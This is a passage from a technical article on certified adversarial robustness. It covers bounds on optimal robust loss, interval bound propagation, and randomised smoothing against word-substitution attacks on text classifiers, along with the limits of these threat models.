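L*ₙ limits what any classifier can achieve on a dataset, but it provides no guarantee for a particular deployed classifier. A certificate guarantees that an attack cannot change the classifier's prediction on a given input. *S-GBT* (2026) reports that researchers have used interval bound propagation to obtain certificates for text as well as images. This method starts with the range of values that each input feature can take under attack and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the predicted label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, the input is certified. The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how units depend on each other, so a safe input may get no certificate. For instance, if x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, although it is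 always 0.

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. *CluCERT* (2025) gives a version for attackers who replace up to d words in a text of n words. It keeps s words chosen at random and hides the rest before classifying. The classifier sees none of the replaced words with probability at least

(n−d choose s) / (n choose s).

If none of the kept words were replaced, the classifier gives the same answer as for the original text. The attack can therefore change each label's probability by at most Δ, which is 1 minus the fraction of possible selections that contain no replaced words. For a text of 100 words with 10 kept and 2 replaced, Δ is about 0.19. With two labels, a prediction is safe if its probability is above 0.69. *CluCERT* refines the calculation with a factor for how stable the predictions are when the meaning stays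 the same.

| | Applies to | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset optimum L*ₙ | Every classifier, on the listed examples | No classifier has a lower robust loss on them | Whether training can find a classifier that comes close |
| Bound propagation | One network at one input | No permitted alteration changes the prediction | Whether an input without a certificate is unsafe |
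| Randomised smoothing | One smoothed classifier at one input | The most common answer stays the same, usually with a chosen level of confidence | Whether the classifier is robust without the added randomness |

A certificate for a new input whose true label is unknown proves that the classifier's answer is stable, but the answer could still be wrong. On labelled test images, the measured loss is the share that are misclassified or lack a certificate, and it is an upper bound on L* for those images. With 10,000 independent test images and a network fixed in advance, adding 0.012 to this loss gives an upper bound on L* for the population with 95% confidence. The certified CIFAR-10 network from the opening comparison has a loss of 0.596 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.42, so the population L* is at most about 0.61 at that confidence level. The dataset optimum at this budget is 0, so these two results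 leave almost the whole range from 0 to 0.61 possible for its value in the population.

### When the attacker does not fit the model

All the bounds on L* assume that an alteration leaves the true label unchanged. García Trillos and García Trillos formalize this by making the attacker's cost infinite for any change of label. Yet every conflict casts doubt on the assumption. If an attacker can turn a 4 and a 9 into the same image, either that image is ambiguous or the attacker has changed the true label of at least one of them. A positive L*ₙ on clearly labelled images is therefore a sign that the budget is too large for the assumption to hold. Bhagoji and colleagues similarly propose using their bound to judge whether a budget is large or small. But an L*ₙ of zero doesn't show that the assumption holds, because an attacker could turn a bird into a convincing plane that isn't in the dataset.

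Real attackers may also make changes that no norm ball describes. If a real attacker can do everything that the model allows and more, L* is at least as high, so the lower bound still holds. But a bound for ℓ2 attacks need not apply to an attacker who can rotate a road sign and cannot alter individual pixels. The same problem affects certificates. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) gives a method suited to attacks that substitute words without changing the length of the text, and leaves inserting and deleting words to future work.

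Finally, the defender has to guess the attacker's budget. A curve of L* against ε shows the lowest loss at each budget separately, and a single classifier may not achieve all of these values. In the earlier Gaussian example, the classifier that was best without an attacker did worse at ε = 0.3 than guessing the label. A wrong guess about the budget may matter less when all the plausible budgets are small. Under the smoothness conditions of Morris and colleagues, the optimal boundaries for small budgets lie close to the optimal boundary without an attacker, and so close to each other. However, the constant in their bound typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so the budgets may have to be very small for this to hold for images.

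### Larger datasets and text

In 2023, Dai and colleagues computed truncated bounds on L* for the full training sets of MNIST, with 60,000 images, and of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 50,000 each. These are the largest datasets for which L* was bounded in the studies described here. In October 2025, García Trillos and García Trillos extended the method to new losses, but their experiments used only 200 MNIST images. The recent work on text described above certifies particular models instead of computing L*.

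Computing L*ₙ for text would be possible in principle, because the conflict hypergraph does not require a norm. If an attacker may replace up to d words in each text with any other words, two texts with different labels conflict exactly when they have the same length and differ in at most 2d positions. With d = 2, two 100-word film reviews would have to share at least 96 words in the same positions to conflict. Apart from near-duplicates, a collection of reviews is unlikely to contain such a pair, so L*ₙ would be 0 or close to it, even if an attacker could easily fool the models trained on those reviews.
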